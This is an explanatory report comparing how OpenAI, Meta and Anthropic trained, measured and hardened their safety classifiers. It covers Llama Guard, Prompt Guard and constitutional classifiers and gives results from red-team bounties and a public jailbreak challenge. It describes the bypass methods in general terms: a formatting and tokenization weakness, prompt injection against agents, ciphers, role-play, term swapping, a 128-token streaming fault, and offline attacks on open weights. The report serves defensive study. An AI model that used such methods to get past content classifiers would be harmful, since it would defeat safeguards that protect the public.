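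No general-purpose successor had appeared by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that developers could request moderation scores along with a model's answer from June 2026, but this used the existing classifier. The model was also absent from OpenAI's list of planned retirements, even though the list included versions of GPT-4o itself. (OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a written policy at run time, separately in October 2025.)

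The only new model on the endpoint is a classifier that helps reviewers find images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI gave approved organisations access to it on 16 November 2026. In OpenAI's early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The drop was therefore almost entirely in false alarms. In a test on production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

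OpenAI's 2024 announcement and 2026 developer document on its general-purpose moderation models report accuracy on test sets, but neither gives an attack success rate or the number of red-team rounds the model went through. The published results show that the endpoint became better at classifying text in Telugu, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it also became harder to fool deliberately.

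## Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, version by version

Meta publishes the weights of its classifiers (the numbers that make up a trained model), while OpenAI runs its moderation models on its own servers. Anyone can therefore download a copy of Meta's classifiers and change or attack it. Meta's two families are Llama Guard, which checks users' messages and models' answers for harmful content, and Prompt Guard, which checks for attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful.

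Meta released four numbered versions of Llama Guard between December 2023 and April 2025, and two of Prompt Guard. Most of the documented changes to Llama Guard added categories, languages or image input. The evidence of hardening against attacks is much clearer for Prompt Guard.

### The first Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a classifier. Llama Guard takes its categories as text in each input, whereas OpenAI's moderation model has a fixed set. The input contains an instruction to check either the user's or the model's messages, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, and the conversation. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as the score.

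If every training example came with the same list of categories, the model could learn to ignore the list. The team therefore removed some categories that an example did not violate and kept its label. In other copies, it removed every category the example violated and changed the label to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

The training data began with opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. One of Meta's models wrote answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers in six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. The red-teamers were annotating data, not attacking Llama Guard, and Inan and colleagues kept this work separate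 from red-teaming for Meta's production models.

Outside contractors red-teamed Llama Guard before release out of concern that someone might use it as a chatbot, since it had no safety training of its own. The paper reports no test of how easily people could get harmful content past the classifier, although it warns that prompt injection might alter or bypass the classifier's judgments.

At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.872 on prompts and 0.884 on answers. Inan and colleagues give no false-positive rate, but their precision, recall and label counts imply about 11% for both, assuming the test set had the same mix of labels as the whole collection. The overall scores mainly reflect performance on criminal planning, which made up 58% of the harmful prompts. The whole collection had only 166 prompts about weapons and 89 about self-harm, and a quarter of the data went to testing.

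On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation model. On OpenAI's public test set, it scored 0.847 when given OpenAI's categories, slightly below the OpenAI model's 0.856. Adding two to four examples per category to the input raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

A company using Llama Guard can respond to a new kind of harm by editing the model's list of harm categories, without retraining it. Such edits are unlikely to help much against new ways of disguising a harm already on the list.

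### Versions 2 to 4

Each new version started from a different base model.

| Version | Release | Base model | Categories | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | New taxonomy |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Seven more languages, misuse of code tools |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Smaller size |
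| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 13 | Image input |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | Several images at once |

For version 2, Meta replaced its own six categories with a taxonomy based on one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The new list separated crimes the first version had grouped together and gave child sexual exploitation its own category. Version 3 covered 13 hazards from that taxonomy, including defamation, elections and "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta added a fourteenth, for attempts to abuse a system that runs code. It also added harmless examples to version 3's training data to reduce false positives.

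Llama Guard 4 combined the text and image classifiers. According to the *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card, Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each such layer in Scout has one "expert" network that processes every token and sixteen others that each process only some. Meta deleted the sixteen, along with the component that chose between them, and fine-tuned what remained. The training data came from the two larger Llama Guard 3 models, plus examples with several images and more multilingual text, some written by human experts and some translated from English. It had about three text-only examples for every one with images.

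The card mentions no red-team data, but in it Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities and promises to look into using the reports in future versions. In March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page still described Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model.

### Scores on four different test sets

Meta measured each version on an internal test set that changed with every release, so only figures in the same column of the table below share a test set. Each cell gives F1, followed by the false-positive rate where available.

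| Version | 2023 set, answers | Llama Guard 2 set | Llama Guard 3 set, English answers | Llama Guard 4 set, English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.884, about 11% | 0.665 | | |
| Llama Guard 2 | | 0.915, 4.0% | 0.877, 8.1% | |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | | | 0.939, 4.0% | 0.53, 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | | | | 0.61, 11% |

The F1 scores in the second column come from Featherless' *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B* page, which summarises Meta's results. The 4.0% comes from AI/ML API's *Llama Guard 2 (8B)* page and is less certain, since both companies only host the model. The third column comes from Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card. For the fourth, the Llama Guard 4 card gives the new model's scores and the change from version 3, so subtracting that change gives version 3's scores.

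Version 4 beat version 3 when Meta tested them together, even though the highest F1 scores for versions 1 to 4 are 0.884, 0.915, 0.939 and 0.61. Every version that appears in two columns did worse on the later test set.

For Llama Guard 1, the new taxonomy probably explains much of the drop, because Meta tested the model on categories it had not been trained on. Llama Guard 3's fall from 0.939 to 0.53 is harder to explain. The later test weights every category equally, including those where the classifier is weakest. Harmful answers may also have been rarer in that test, which would lower F1 even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

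Neither explanation is enough, so the newer tests must contain harder examples or apply a different standard for harm. To score an F1 of 0.939, the classifier had to catch at least 88% of harmful answers, but it caught 65% on the later set. That rate does not depend on how common harmful answers are. Weighting does not explain the similar fall for the vision model either. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* card gives F1 scores for 13 categories, with an unweighted average of 0.88. On the newer test with single images, which also weights categories equally, the model scored 0.30.

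The comparisons within a column are more useful. Llama Guard 3 had half the false-positive rate of version 2 and a higher F1. Llama Guard 4 caught 4 percentage points more of the harmful English answers than version 3 and flagged 3 points fewer of the harmless ones. Since both rates improved, a changed threshold alone can't explain the gain.

Other results were mixed. On XSTest, a public test that includes harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, Llama Guard 3 had a lower false-positive rate than version 2 but the same F1, so it must also have caught slightly fewer harmful prompts. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on extra multilingual data, but in the seven languages other than English it caught 43% of harmful answers, 2 percentage points less than version 3. Its false-positive rate in those languages fell from 4% to 3%, and its F1 stayed at 0.51.

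Llama Guard 4 improved most on prompts with images. It caught 41% of harmful answers to prompts with one image, up from 31% for the older model, and 61% of those to prompts with several images, up from 41%. The second comparison favours the new model because the older one could accept only one image, so Meta gave it only the last image in each prompt.

Like OpenAI's published results, these scores don't show whether any version became harder to fool deliberately. Comparisons of how the versions perform under attack have come mainly from outside researchers. Changing the base model each time could have removed old weaknesses and introduced new ones.

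### The first Prompt Guard

Meta addressed deliberate attacks with a separate classifier, Prompt Guard. The Llama Guard 4 model card repeats the warning that attackers might bypass the model, and refers readers to Prompt Guard.

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024. It is far smaller than Llama Guard, with 86 million parameters in its main network, so a developer can run it before every call to a chatbot. The *Prompt-Guard-86M* card describes three labels. "Jailbreak" covers text that explicitly tries to override a model's instructions. "Injection" covers any instruction that seems out of place, such as a line in a web page telling an AI system to recommend a certain product. Anything else is "benign". Meta suggested checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give instructions, and checking outside material for both.

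Meta trained Prompt Guard on public collections of harmless text and known attacks, synthetic injections, and attacks from red-teaming earlier versions. Meta had therefore hardened the model somewhat before its first public release, but it did not publish how many red-team rounds it ran or how often the attacks succeeded.

Meta reported the share of attacks Prompt Guard caught and its false-positive rate instead of F1. On test data from the same collections as the training data, Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless text. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar English collection, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%, and 91.5% of machine-translated attacks, with a rate of 5.3%. On a difficult set of instructions hidden in documents, it caught 71.4%, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

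Soon after the release, outside researchers found that a simple formatting change defeated the classifier. Its scores on unfamiliar datasets had not revealed this weakness.

### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents (systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending email). In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) compare Prompt Guard 2 with the first version on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from sources that Meta had not used in training. The table also includes results from Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* card. Within each row, all figures come from the same test set.

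| | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Benign, injection, jailbreak | Benign, malicious | Benign, malicious |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Area under the ROC curve, multilingual | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Attacks on agents prevented | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
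| Time to check 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

(The *LlamaFirewall* paper prints 0.98 for the 86M model's English area under the curve, probably because a digit dropped out.)

#### A narrower task

Meta removed the "injection" label in Prompt Guard 2, which targets only explicit attempts to override instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that trying to detect every misplaced instruction produced too many false positives, because the classifier had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. A recipe page, for example, is full of instructions, nearly all of them harmless.

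Meta assigned subtler injections to AlignmentCheck, an experimental safeguard in which a large language model compares an agent's actions with the user's request. AlignmentCheck has the context that Prompt Guard lacks, but it is much slower. The 97.5% in the table measures Prompt Guard 2 on its narrower task, so it does not show how well the classifier handles the injections that Meta dropped from its scope.

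#### The training objective

A classifier of this kind produces a raw score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Ordinary training, which uses cross-entropy loss, rewards the classifier for becoming more certain about examples it already labels correctly. It can do this by memorising peculiarities of the harmless training text. Harmless text from other sources may lack those peculiarities and so get a high attack score.

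Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy. With *f*_b as the raw score for "benign" and *f*_m as the raw score for "malicious", the standard definition is

*E(x)* = −log(exp *f*_b*(x)* + exp *f*_m*(x)*).

A very large score for either label makes the energy strongly negative. The new objective is, in outline,

loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty for strongly negative energy on benign prompts,

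where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the classifier is reasonably sure that a training prompt is harmless, it gains little by becoming surer, so it has less reason to memorise.

The first version's results show why this could matter. Its area under the curve was 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 21.2% of attacks. This can happen if slightly more than 1% of harmless prompts score higher than most attacks. To keep false positives to 1%, the developer has to set the threshold among those prompts' scores, and most attacks fall below it.

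With that area under the curve, Prompt Guard 1 must have caught at least 74% of the same attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The jump from 21.2% to 97.5% is real and useful to anyone who needs few false positives, but it exaggerates how bad the old classifier was at telling attacks from harmless text. The fix mostly stopped a small group of harmless prompts from scoring higher than the attacks.

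Meta credits the new objective for the jump, but it also enlarged the training data and narrowed the task. It published no test that changed only the objective.

#### Tokenization

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a classifier processes it. An attacker may be able to make a familiar attack split in an unfamiliar way, so that the classifier fails to detect it but a larger model can still interpret it. Meta modified the tokenizer to resist such attacks.

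The tokenizer change is the one most clearly aimed at attackers. It also fits the weakness outsiders had exposed, although neither the paper nor the card mentions their finding. Changing the tokenizer can block a class of disguises at once, whereas retraining on examples might cover only the variants in the training set. But Meta gives no before-and-after results for such attacks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

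Meta also trained Prompt Guard 2 on attacks from red-teaming earlier versions, as it had done with the model's predecessor. This data and the tokenizer change were responses to attacks. Meta narrowed the task and changed the objective because of false positives.

#### A smaller model

The 22M model exists mainly to save time and money. It takes about a fifth as long as the 86M model to check a text. In English, it misses 11.3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the larger model. In other languages, it does worse than even the first Prompt Guard, because no multilingual version of its base model existed at that size.

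#### Results with agents

The improvement was much smaller in AgentDojo, a public benchmark where agents carry out tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material they read. Meta set each classifier's threshold so that false positives reduced the agents' task success by 3%. Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks, and the new 86M model prevented 81.2%. The share that got through fell by about two-fifths, from 32.4% to 18.8%, compared with a 97% drop in the share of missed attacks on the private test set.

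At a stricter threshold, the 86M model reduced attack success from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task success fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. AlignmentCheck reduced attack success further, to 2.9%, but task success fell to 43.1%. With both safeguards, attack success was 1.8% and task success was 42.7%.

Even these attacks were not adaptive, because Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the classifiers on recordings of agents facing one type of attack. Meta warns in both Prompt Guard model cards that adaptive attacks may succeed.

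### How open weights affect repairs

Attackers can download Prompt Guard and work on it in private. At the speed Meta reports, one A100 graphics processor could check about 935,000 full-length prompts a day with the 86M model, even one at a time. Attackers also see the exact score for each attempt and can use the weights to work out which changes would lower it. Meta acknowledged in its first Prompt Guard card that attackers might do this. If a classifier is kept on a company's servers, attackers have to send it messages, so the company can limit how many they send, ban suspicious accounts and keep successful attacks as training data.

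An attack that gets past a downloaded copy of the classifier should also get past every unmodified copy running at the same threshold. The guarded chatbot may still refuse, and the attacker might not be able to test that offline.

Meta also cannot install a repaired model on other people's systems. Daily retraining, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, only helps a company that runs the classifier itself. Meta can publish a better model and tell people to use it. Its *Prompt Guard* documentation tells developers to migrate to version 2, but many seem not to have done so. In early June 2026, more than a year after version 2's release, Hugging Face, which hosts the models, showed 897,744 downloads of the first version over the previous month and 147,935 of the new 86M model.

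Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a copy running on a company's server since 2024 adds nothing to the monthly count. Some people also download old versions for research. Still, a six-to-one ratio suggests that the version with the known bypass remained in wide use.

Upgrading to Prompt Guard 2 requires developers to reset their thresholds and repeat any fine-tuning they did on their own data. The new version has two labels instead of three, so developers who relied on the "injection" label also have to rewrite that part of their system and find another way to catch subtle injections.

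Open weights also help defenders. Outside researchers can look for weaknesses without Meta's permission, and a developer who learns of an attack can retrain a private copy without waiting for Meta. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on each application's data to improve its accuracy. Fine-tuning also changes the model slightly, so an attack developed on the public version may not work on the fine-tuned copy, though a developer would have to test that before relying on it.

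## How constitutional classifiers were trained and first attacked

Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, so it can replace one without waiting for other companies to upgrade. It also designed their training to make replacement quick. Sharma and colleagues had language models write training examples from a list of rules, and the models can write new examples if the rules change. OpenAI's moderation team, by contrast, needed annotators to label each new batch of traffic.

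The team built two main versions of the classifiers. Over two months, 183 people attacked the first, a prototype that was too strict to deploy. The second, a redesign, blocked far fewer ordinary requests, but its published results came from automated tests.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic first prompted ordinary language models to act as classifiers, and outside groups attacked these early versions. The team then moved to fine-tuned classifiers because it could fix their weaknesses systematically and they cost less to run.

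Training starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of topics the classifier should block and topics it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed topics include common medicines, household products and school chemistry.

A helpful-only model writes questions that cover all of these topics, then writes both harmful and harmless answers. It still sometimes refuses, so another model filters out the refusals. The team knows what it asked for in each case, so it doesn't need annotators to label the results.

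Labels taken from prompts had made OpenAI's 2022 classifier worse. Anthropic covered a much narrower subject with newer models, which may have made its labels more accurate.

The team then makes altered copies of the examples, a step called data augmentation. Models translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewrite the text in the style of known jailbreaks. They also combine several of these changes. Each copy keeps the label of the original because its meaning hasn't changed.

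Some training data comes from automated red-teaming, where a model generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. At first, training on these attacks made the classifier less effective and too quick to block harmless prompts, because many of the attacks got answers that looked harmful but did not address the original question. The team therefore kept an attack only if the resulting answer overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the plain question. It also added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

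These attacks and the harmless questions that balanced them generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. In the experiments from 2019 to 2022, by contrast, each new classifier learned mainly from people's successful attacks.

The last ingredient is a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. The pool came from a contractor, according to Anthropic's February 2025 post about the classifiers, and the paper confirms that the team did not use customers' conversations for it.

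Other developers have since adopted the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weights input classifier whose constitution pairs harmful behaviour with legitimate uses of the same subject, such as journalism and support for victims. Its developers fix the constitution before generating any data. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating a constitution regularly as tests expose weaknesses.

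### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to give its verdict by completing a sentence. The system places the user's message inside a description of the task, and the model continues the text with its verdict, much as in Llama Guard. The team also tried adding a separate scoring layer to the model, but this performed worse, perhaps because language models already learn to complete text in their original training.

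The input classifier blocks forbidden topics and any attempt to set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer, even if the hidden content is harmless. This was meant to make up for the output classifier not having access to the question. Attackers later found ways around both classifiers.

### The output classifier

For the output classifier, the team used a separate scoring layer, called a value head, that produces a harm score at every token. The value head was somewhat less accurate than sentence completion, but it made streaming simpler.

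Suppose an answer has *T* tokens, and let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let *p*ₖ be the classifier's estimate, after reading the first *k* tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. The training loss is

loss = λ × *L*_NTP + Σₖ₌₁ᵀ [−*y* log *p*ₖ − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₖ)].

The sum penalises the classifier at each token for how far its prediction is from the correct label. *L*_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps preserve the model's language ability during fine-tuning, and λ sets its weight.

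A harmful answer of 400 tokens therefore gives the classifier 400 predictions to make, and the correct one is "harmful" every time, even at the first token, which is almost never dangerous by itself. One reason is that the training data has only one label per answer and doesn't mark where the harm begins. The more important reason is that a classifier that judged only the text so far would react after the user had already read something harmful. Predicting how the answer will end may let it stop the answer earlier.

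The drawback is that harmful and harmless answers can begin in the same way. If a share *q* of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, the classifier minimizes its loss on that opening by giving it a score of *q*. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, which is the correct probability of harm in the training data. In real traffic, though, the same opening might lead to harm once in 100,000 answers, and a system with a low threshold could cut off the 99,999 harmless answers too.

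Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by changing what counts as the prediction. Once the system stops an answer it cannot restart it, so the highest score so far determines what the user sees. The team therefore moved gradually from the current score to the highest one:

*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) σ(*z*ₖ) + ω max_{*j* ≤ *k*} σ(*z*ⱼ).

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score at token *k*, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

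With ω at 1, a false alarm at token 50 of a harmless 400-token answer counts against the classifier 351 times if no later token scores higher. This teaches it not to raise its score until it is confident. The team avoided starting with ω at 1 because only the highest-scoring token would then influence each update, which can make training unstable. Cunningham and colleagues later got better results training linear probes with a different loss, which gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

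The team tested whether the redesigned system stopped answers soon enough by running it on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, the team kept only the text a user would have seen before the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge it. The model rated this text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

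### The private bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers for the prototype through an invite-only programme on HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report security flaws). When Anthropic announced the programme in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

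Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, choosing them mostly by having Claude 3 Opus grade their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The team counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They included university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Together they worked an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

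Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find one strategy that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them all. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a rubric as an unguarded model's answer. For most of the programme, Anthropic let participants resubmit once after telling them which of their answers had passed, feedback that a criminal would not normally get.

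Participants submitted 113 reports, and the team set aside 28 that were invalid, off the subject or replaced by a later version. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no single report answered more than five questions, but the best participant answered six across several reports.

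Success varied by question. More than 30 reports answered the easiest, but only four answered the hardest. A different choice of questions could have made the same classifier look much stronger or weaker, so Sharma and colleagues advise choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

The figures may overstate how much useful help participants obtained. In many of the best reports, participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to include items on the rubric. The team concluded that its grading was easier to beat than its classifiers. The successful reports did not include several well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

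On the other hand, a prototype that refused so much ordinary traffic should be hard to break. There were also only 183 active participants. If each had had a 1-in-60 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there would still have been almost a 5% chance that nobody found one. A public chatbot may face far more attackers.

#### What partial answers might be worth

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much the prototype would hinder someone attempting a long scientific process. They assumed that an attacker completes each step with a probability of 95% if the chatbot gives full detail and 50% if it gives half. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

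0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The paper estimates that the classifiers cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 100,000 for a process with 50 steps. Nearly all of that reduction comes from compounding a modest disadvantage at each step. With five steps, the same assumptions give only about a threefold reduction, (0.95 / 0.77)⁵.

The model also allows the attacker only one try at each step. The paper acknowledges that in practice people can notice a mistake and ask another question, so the factor of 100,000 is not a reliable estimate of real protection.

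#### The 128-token fault

The one report that had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak depended on the deployment bug mentioned earlier. The bug could release 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words) after a flag, enough to include an important quantity or step.

The classifier had flagged the answer correctly, but the software that should have acted on the flag failed, so testing the classifier alone would not have found this fault. Anthropic had reason to exclude the report when judging its classifiers, but the deployed system still released the text, and an attacker would not care which component had failed.

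Cunningham and colleagues later reported that infrastructure bugs had created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming, and they called for testing the whole system. A developer that retrains a classifier should therefore attack the new version with the streaming software and settings it will use in deployment.

### Replaying the attacks with fewer defences

The team's replay of attacks against four versions of the chatbot, mentioned earlier, used a random 10% of the prompts from the bounty.

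| System | Attack success rate | Relative to the helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% | 88% |
| With an input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

The 16% baseline is probably low because participants had reworded so many questions. An unguarded model will answer a question that rewording has made harmless, but the answer will contain too little of the forbidden information to count as a success.

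The last column is therefore more informative. If roughly 16% of the prompts could have produced a harmful answer at all, the two classifiers together stopped about 97% of those. Adding the output classifier cut the remaining successful attacks by three-quarters.

The comparison is unfair to safety training because participants had shaped their prompts to beat a system with classifiers, so the prompts contained little that safety training could detect as harmful. But it also makes safety training look too strong. Against a model with safety training alone, participants could have asked for what they wanted much more directly, and would probably have succeeded far more than 14% of the time. The team's next test supports this.

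### The redesign

The team then rebuilt the classifiers, mainly to reduce false positives and cost. It wrote a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It also greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, generated more training data and augmented it in more ways. Finally, it built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The list of harmless topics included some harmful ones, such as forging identity documents, because the classifiers had to learn to flag only chemical weapons, while other safeguards handled other crimes. Including data from the full list improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they teach it to give ordinary chemistry questions low scores. The developer can then lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking those questions.

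For a similar reason, the team started from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained on text. A version with safety training did worse, probably because it had already learned a standard of harm that could differ from the constitution's. For instance, it might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, even if the constitution allowed some.

The team also dropped the data from automated red-teaming. That data had improved the prototype, but its supposedly harmless questions were too close to the topics the new constitution prohibited, which made the line between allowed and prohibited questions less clear. The listed changes also don't include training on the bounty hunters' successful attacks. The redesign followed a red-team round, but the paper attributes its improvement to better rules and more synthetic data.

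#### The automated test

For the new test, the team generated jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The prompts combined techniques from published research, techniques its red-teamers had used against prototypes, and changes such as translation and ciphers. The team discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which avoided the low baseline of the earlier comparison.

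In this test, 86% of attacks succeeded against safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with the redesigned classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. They also outperformed three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as classifiers, even though Sonnet is larger than Haiku, the model the classifiers were built on.

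This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than facing live attackers in several ways. The team chose the classifiers' two thresholds using its jailbreak dataset, although adjusting them on thousands of attacks probably did not inflate the result much. The test also mainly judged complete answers, so it could miss harmful text that appeared before a block. Based on the separate check on streaming, counting that text might add about one percentage point to the success rate.

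It is also unclear how much the attacks differed from the training data. The paper presents the result as a test on held-out attacks and describes a set of 5,681 that used techniques absent from that data, but Anthropic's post describes a set of 10,000 prompts. If the 4.4% comes from the larger set, some of those attacks resembled ones the classifiers were trained on.

No single technique got answers to all ten questions, which is some evidence against a universal jailbreak. But the prompts were fixed in advance, while a human attacker can work out why an attack failed, try something else, and build on the one attack in 20 that still works.

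#### Size, data and augmentation

The team also measured what made these classifiers stronger by comparing how many attacks they caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Across five model sizes, larger classifiers consistently caught more. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack. More training data helped substantially, and more kinds of augmentation generally helped too.

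Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. The attacks were unfamiliar because of how they disguised the questions, and an output classifier sees only the answers, so this result does not mean the classifiers were unusually good at handling new threats. The team also noticed that these disguises tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

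Based on these results, a developer can strengthen a classifier without knowing what the next attack will look like. However, a larger classifier uses more computing power for every conversation, including harmless ones.

#### No bounty hunters

Participants in the private bounty never attacked the redesigned classifiers, so the paper's human testing and its evidence of practicality concern different systems.

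The team replayed its sample of bounty prompts against classifiers built with the new method and the original, broader constitution. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative.

Later red-teaming justified that caution. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack another system with separate input and output classifiers, trained on synthetic data in the same way. Four of the jailbreaks the attackers found got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers estimated that these jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours' work.

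## The public challenge of February 2025 and the standing bounty that followed

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited the public to attack it for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight.

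### A week of attacks

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, an average of roughly 11 hours per participant. The count includes only people who got past the first question, so it seems to leave out anyone who tried but never passed a level.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants (one of them a team of two) did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and called another's result borderline. The remaining two had combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

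Participants succeeded most often by disguising text with codes, setting up role-play, swapping dangerous terms for harmless ones, and prompt injection.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Someone working eight hours a day would reach 33 hours on the fifth day and 50 on the seventh. The five days without a full pass may therefore mostly reflect how long the work took. Some people may also have started late, because Anthropic offered prize money only from the third day.

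A method that worked on some questions did not automatically work on the rest. Participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and those who passed the sixth needed at least 40 rounds of grader feedback.

The answers participants obtained were usually less complete than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers earned about 69% as many rubric points as the unguarded model's answers. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better (4.8 against 4.4). Anthropic also acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the gap does not measure how much more they could have extracted.

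### Why Anthropic left the classifiers alone

Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week because it wanted participants to find jailbreaks for that set. If it had patched the classifiers on the fourth day, people who had spent 30 hours on an attack might have had to start again.

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a live service would be, for two reasons. The first is that participants could press a button to have a grader check the chatbot's answers. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right, which is much slower and harder. The 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question suggest that the grader helped a great deal.

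The second reason is that a company can respond to attacks on a live service. Anthropic could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. This helps, but how much depends on how quickly the company notices and acts. Three months later, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. At that speed, it might or might not have fixed the weakness in a live service before the week was over.

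Detection has also proved less useful than Anthropic expected. In May 2025 it planned to find jailbreaks partly through offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

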